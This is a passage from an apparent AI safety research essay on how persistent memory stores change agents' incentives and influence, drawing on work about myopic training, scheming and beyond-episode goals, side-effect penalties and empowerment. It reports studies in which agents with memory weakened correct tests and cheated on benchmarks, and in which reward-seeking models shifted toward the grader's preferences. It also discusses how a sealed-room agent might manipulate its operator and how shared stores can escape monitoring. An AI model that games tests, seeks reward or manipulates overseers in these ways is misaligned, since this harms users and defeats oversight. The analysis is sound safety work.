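These tasks had only two steps, whereas a memory store can last for months. MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits within one step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. The proof depends only on which rewards count towards each choice, so it holds whether the memory belongs to the agent or to its environment. An agent without that incentive could still set up a longer hack by accident, if the first step also brought an immediate reward. A longer horizon can also lower the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

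The method's definition of a step depends on whether memory belongs to the agent or its environment. A step ends with a reward or with a response from the environment that the agent could take into account. If memory belongs to the environment, text from a memory store is such a response, so reading a note begins a new step. If memory belongs to the agent, writing a note and reading it back could fall within one step. A hack that used the note would then be a single-step hack, which the method isn't meant to prevent. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by stating exactly which outputs receive credit for which rewards.

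### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Carlsmith's report distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is any natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation, after which a developer gives reward. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. If the weight updates never depend on anything that happens more than ten minutes after an action, the incentivized episode is at most ten minutes long. A model has a beyond-episode goal if it cares about consequences after the incentivized episode ends. Carlsmith treats such goals as one of three requirements for scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

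The two meanings of "episode" don't always match. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Even if a developer calls each day an episode, training could still push the agent to give the points. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that Q-learning sometimes would, but REINFORCE wouldn't.

Memory that persists between sessions doesn't by itself lengthen the incentivized episode. If Thursday's reward affects how training treats what the agent wrote to memory on Monday, both sessions lie within the incentivized episode, and wanting the 13 points is an ordinary goal. If training counts only the reward received by Monday evening, wanting those points is a beyond-episode goal. Such a goal need not be sinister, since most users want an assistant that leaves useful notes.

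Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode counts only consequences that affect training after they have happened, not those a supervisor predicts. If an overseer awards 3 points for a note that looks likely to help the next session, the model learns to help that session, but the incentivized episode is still one session long. Carlsmith admits that the definition becomes awkward where a longer-term goal earns more reward in the short term. A commenter on the forum version of the text calls the concept confused and argues that it makes some conclusions about beyond-episode goals true by definition, when the outcomes those conclusions rule out might only be rare.

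A beyond-episode goal may survive training because goals don't come with time limits. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, whether or not that happens within the five minutes. Training works against such a goal when pursuing it lowers reward. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century would score badly. The note in the two-session example reduces reward by 1 point, so training on single sessions would discourage it, but that training wouldn't discourage a note that didn't reduce reward.

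Emptying the store before every task, as AtomMem does, may hide the problem. A model with the goal of helping later tasks would have no reason to write notes for them if it predicted that the notes would be deleted. It would then never sacrifice reward to write them during training, so training couldn't discourage it from doing so. The same model might behave differently in a product where its notes last. Tests that always start and end with an empty store couldn't show whether current models have such goals.

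Carlsmith's definition also assumes that learning happens through weight updates. Suppose a harness keeps the notes from sessions that users rated highly and deletes the rest. The weights never change, but notes that lead to high ratings accumulate. On the outside framing, training ended before deployment and only the environment is changing. On the inside framing, rewards are still reshaping the agent, and the relevant horizon could be as long as the notes survive. It seems sensible to analyse the selection of notes as training on either framing, since Krueger and colleagues found that selection can produce behaviour that the learner's own updates would not.

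### A route is not a motive

A memory store gives every session a route from its outputs to the inputs of later sessions, but this doesn't show that the agent has a motive to use that route. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared six frontier models, including several Claude models and GPT-5.6, with and without notes from earlier sessions. Agents with notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests later weakened correct tests that were catching broken safeguards. The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, and the increase was larger for the stronger Sonnet and Opus models.

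Liang and colleagues trace such failures to overgeneralisation, both when an agent writes a note and when it acts on one. An agent that records "update the tests when they fail" after one justified repair can do harm weeks later by following that note, even if it never had a goal for the later session. Myopic training wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because there may be no long-term plan for the training to remove.

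To identify an agent's motive, an experiment has to change what the agent stands to gain. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this for a different motive, the wish to please whatever grades the model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned models on invented documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards, then measured how far the models' behaviour shifted to match. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards, behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 per cent on average, compared with 33 per cent in the unmodified model. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during reinforcement learning.

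The same approach could test for concern about later sessions. An experimenter could lead one copy of a model to believe that its notes will survive and another to believe that someone will delete them, then see which copy gives up a point to write a note. The prompt would have to leave out any instruction to save notes, because a model that writes them only to follow instructions would write them in both cases.

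## What lies within the agent's sphere of influence

In a causal diagram, an agent's sphere of influence consists of the variables outside the agent that can be reached by following arrows from its actions, directly or through other variables. Ward and colleagues point out that an agent can't cause an outcome, intentionally or otherwise, unless a path leads from its decision to that outcome.

When the assistant saved Acme's preference on Monday, the write affected several later variables:

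| Variable affected by Monday's write | Outside framing | Inside framing |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the Acme file | In the sphere | Part of the agent |
| Text that the model retrieves on Thursday | In the sphere | Part of the agent |
| Email that Acme receives | In the sphere | In the sphere |
| Acme's reply | In the sphere | In the sphere |

Counting the store as part of the agent shortens the list, but the email and the reply stay on it because the note still affects them through what the agent does on Thursday. Under this view, someone who listed only what the agent did to its surroundings on Monday would miss the email.

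### What the agent has a reason to affect

An agent can affect many things that make no difference to its objective. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, separate the two with what they call an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one over a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d, given what the agent has observed. U is the agent's utility. U(X_d) is the utility it would get if X took the value that d would have given it, while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to a utility.

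Writing the note lowers Monday's score from 10 to 9 and raises Thursday's from 10 to 13. If both sessions count, the best policy is to write it, for a total of 22. If the agent lost the point on Monday but the file stayed as it was without the note, the total would be 9 + 10 = 19. Because the totals differ, the agent has a control incentive over the file. If only Monday counts, the best policy is not to write the note, and it would earn 10 whatever the file contained. The agent then has no incentive to control the file, although the file is still within its influence.

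The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision. To apply it to two sessions, we can hold Thursday's policy fixed and treat Monday's write as the decision. Thursday's action then also lies on the path, so Monday's session has an incentive to control that action too. The arrows are the same whether memory belongs to the agent or to the environment. The two framings differ only in whether this counts as an incentive to control the environment or the agent's own later state.

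The criterion doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it excludes side effects. For example, if a note changed a customer's opinions without affecting reward, the agent would influence those opinions but have no incentive to control them.

### Measuring influence in bits

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity from the agent's actions to its own later sensor readings. This is the most information the agent could send to its future sensors through its choice of actions, whether or not it ever takes those actions. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent's actions can produce.

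Suppose an agent can affect nothing except an 8-bit register, which it can later read. If the register counts as part of the environment, the agent can produce 2⁸ = 256 different readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 256 = 8 bits. If the register counts as part of the agent, the agent's surroundings look the same whatever it does, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

The result also depends on which later variables the researcher counts. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the definition, as a "sensor" that selects parts of the future state. If the sensor left out the register, the result would be 0 bits even with the register placed outside the agent. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) counts influence on every state along the way, which allows at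 most T·log₂|A| bits over T steps with |A| possible actions. By that measure, an agent that could fill the register ten times would have 80 bits of empowerment, although the register's final contents can carry only 8.

A register inside the agent adds nothing to the count, but it can increase the agent's influence over other things. Suppose the agent sees one of 256 equally likely codes on Monday, and on Thursday can light a lamp only by entering that code. If the register stores the code, the agent can choose whether the lamp lights, and a version of empowerment that lets actions depend on earlier observations is 1 bit. Without the register, the agent has to guess, and the value is about 0.037 bits.

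However, bits don't measure importance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit. If memory is treated as part of the environment, a private 8-bit register scores eight times as much as that button, even if nothing ever depends on the register.

### Influence in the other direction

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure how much an agent's observations influence its actions. For an agent in a particular environment, plasticity is the sum over time steps of

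I(O₁, …, Oᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" defines an agent's plasticity as the information that its observations so far carry about its next action, beyond what its earlier actions already reveal. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. It defines both agent and environment as rules that turn a history into the next signal, so swapping actions and observations turns one into the other.

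In the earlier example, an agent sees a fair coin toss on Monday, saves the result and copies the stored bit as its action on Thursday. The table gives the agent's plasticity in bits.

| Store | Framing | Monday | Thursday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Outside | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reliable | Inside | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flips one bit in ten | Outside | 1 | 0.469 | 1.469 |
| Flips one bit in ten | Inside | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

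With a reliable store, the framing affects only the timing of the influence. If the store counts as outside the agent, the write is an action that depends on the coin, and Thursday's action adds nothing to what the write revealed. If the store counts as inside the agent, no action depends on the coin until Thursday. With an unreliable store, the total influence also differs. The flips raise plasticity on the outside framing, because they are new information from the environment, and lower it on the inside framing, because they are memory lapses.

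By this definition, an agent in a deterministic environment always has zero plasticity. So if a reliable store that only the agent writes to counts as part of the environment, it adds no plasticity, because it returns only what the agent put there. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures the influence of observations on the agent's internal state instead of on its actions. If the store is part of that state, this variant would count the coin toss as soon as the agent saved it, even if the agent never acted on it.

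They also prove that an agent can't maximise plasticity and empowerment over the same period. Their example is a mouse in a corridor of lit rooms. A lever has no effect on the light in the first room and controls it completely in the last. A private register is like the last room, because the agent learns nothing new by reading what it has just written. A store that other people fill is more like the first room.

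### Penalties for side effects

Some proposals reduce an agent's influence by subtracting a penalty from its reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state x with a baseline b, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the last step:

d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Here S is the set of states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent could get from x to s. In the undiscounted version, R is the probability of ever reaching s under the best policy for doing so, and the penalty applies only to irreversible changes.

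Suppose the 8-bit register is the whole environment and starts out blank, so the environment has 257 possible states (the blank state and 256 possible contents). If the agent can rewrite and erase the register freely, every state remains reachable and the penalty for a write is 0. If the agent can write only once, the write makes the blank state and the other 255 contents unreachable, and the penalty is 256/257, or about 0.996. If the register is part of the agent instead, the environment's state never changes, so the penalty is 0 in both cases.

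This measure can also miss a harmful deletion. Suppose the assistant deletes the only record of Acme's preference. Under some policy, the assistant would type the same words again, so the old state remains reachable and the undiscounted penalty is 0, even though the assistant no longer knows which words to type. Yet Krakovna and colleagues want to prevent side effects such as the needless deletion of files.

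Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve. They give it a set of auxiliary reward functions and calculate

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is the best return the agent could get on the i-th auxiliary reward after an action, and ∅ means doing nothing. They then divide by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) and multiply by a weight, λ.

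Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for contacting Acme in the way it prefers, and we calculate Q from what the assistant can observe. Saving the preference raises Q from 0.5 to 1, so the penalty before weighting is 0.5/0.5 = 1. Deleting it later lowers Q from 1 to 0.5, for a penalty of 0.5/1 = 0.5. The method penalises deleting the note, but it penalises saving it twice as heavily. Turner and colleagues penalise gains on purpose, because an agent that avoids being switched off also increases what it can achieve.

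This penalty can detect a note through its effects, without counting the file itself. But the designer still has to compare saving the note with not saving it. On the inside framing, "doing nothing" could mean taking no outward action while memory updates as usual. The note would then exist in both cases, and the penalty would be 0. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight λ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but a better weight can't correct a comparison in which the note is saved either way.

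Delayed effects are another difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues include them by simulating what would happen if the agent stayed idle from now on, starting from both the current state and the baseline. If the agent has put a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase falls off and breaks only in the simulation that starts from the current state. A private note has no effect until the agent reads it, so neither simulation includes Thursday's email. If a separate program sent emails based on the note, the simulation from the current state would include them.

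### Removing the incentive instead

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove an agent's reason to influence "delicate" variables, meaning parts of the environment that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be one example. Their training method scores each action by its effect on reward, leaving out any effect that passes through the delicate variables. To do this, it sets those variables to the values they would have had under some default behaviour.

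In the simplest example, an agent wants an ice cream, and a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1 point, while the short path earns 10, but only once the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because it is scored as if the person were still there. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

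If the designer declares the memory store delicate, writing the two-session note scores 9 + 10 = 19 and not writing it scores 20, so the agent won't write the note, though it would still use one it found. This removes the agent's incentive to influence later sessions, but it also removes most of the reason for having a memory.

A designer could instead protect only the customer's opinions. Suppose the assistant could note on Monday which kinds of flattery work on a customer, then use them on Thursday. Monday's note would affect the customer's opinions through the memory file and Thursday's message. Training needs an estimate of what those opinions would otherwise have been, and the estimate mustn't depend on anything the note affects. If the designer forgets the memory file and simulates the default behaviour with the assistant's current notes, Monday's note changes the estimate and the incentive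 to influence the customer's opinions returns. Designers can make this mistake whether they treat memory as part of the agent or part of its environment, but it is probably easier to make when they treat it as part of the agent, because they may leave the agent's internals out of their causal diagrams.

An agent can still influence something after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method for removing such incentives in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Users' preferences still drifted, though more slowly, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

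### Confinement for an episode

Another approach is to confine the agent until its reward can no longer change. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent chooses its actions only for the current episode's reward, and opening the door ends the episode. Its actions can affect the outside world only after that reward is settled, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

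The room delays the agent's influence but doesn't limit how far it eventually extends, because the operator leaves having seen whatever the agent displayed on the screen. A note that outlasts the episode also lets the agent affect what happens afterwards, but doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to do so. Cohen and colleagues' own design has this kind of memory, because the agent learns from the history of all earlier episodes.

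The argument about incentives fails in two cases. If someone outside can read the note during the episode, the room isn't sealed, and the note could cause outside events that raise the current reward. If the agent also counts reward from later episodes, it can write the note to obtain that reward. The argument fails in both cases whether the note is part of the agent or part of the room.

Cohen and colleagues also point out that the agent might suspect its true reward is the number stored in a cell of the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the door opens. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that later changes the cell. They address this by making the agent favour world models that need little working memory to predict an episode, since modelling events outside the room takes extra memory. Under an assumption about those memory requirements,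 they prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling on harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

### Stores with several readers

Peshkin and colleagues base their external memory on stigmergy, which *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* describes as the coordination of behaviour through artifacts in the environment. An agent that writes to a notes file coordinates with its later self, and also influences others if the file is shared.

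If only the agent reads a store, the store affects the world only through the agent's actions, and a developer can catch those effects by checking the actions. A shared store can also affect the world through other agents. Suppose the assistant saves a wrong address for Acme, and a billing agent reads it and sends an invoice there. The assistant took no further action, so a developer who monitors only its messages will miss the invoice. Treating the store as part of both agents doesn't help, because the invoice is outside both.

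The same applies to the 8-bit register. If a sign that the agent can see displays the register's contents, the agent's empowerment is 8 bits even when the register is counted as part of the agent, because the sign can show 256 different values. The earlier figure of 0 assumed that nothing outside the agent read the register.

A person who reads the notes is harder to model, because a note's influence depends on how much the person trusts it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's own outputs affect how quickly this happens. So even if a check at launch shows that no single answer could do much harm, it doesn't establish how much influence the system will have later. The same would apply if a salesperson verified the assistant's notes in the first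 month but copied them without checking by the sixth.

A developer may replace the model but keep the memory store. If the agent is the old model together with its store, its notes continue to affect the world through a different agent after it stops acting. If the agent is whichever model currently uses the store, any emails the new model sends are later actions of the same agent. The old model has a control incentive over those emails only if its objective includes what the new model achieves.

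Deletion can matter more than writing when others depend on a memory store. If the assistant deletes an instruction not to email Acme before June, another agent may send an email in May. Empowerment barely reflects this effect, because adding an option to blank the register raises the number of possible states from 256 to 257, which increases empowerment from 8 bits to about 8.006.

A penalty measured against doing nothing can miss the loss if the application automatically deletes files that no one has opened for a while. An assistant that lets the instruction expire has done nothing, so its penalty is 0. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it. They suggest a baseline in which the car follows the road. The equivalent for a shared store would be a baseline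 in which someone keeps the files that others still need.
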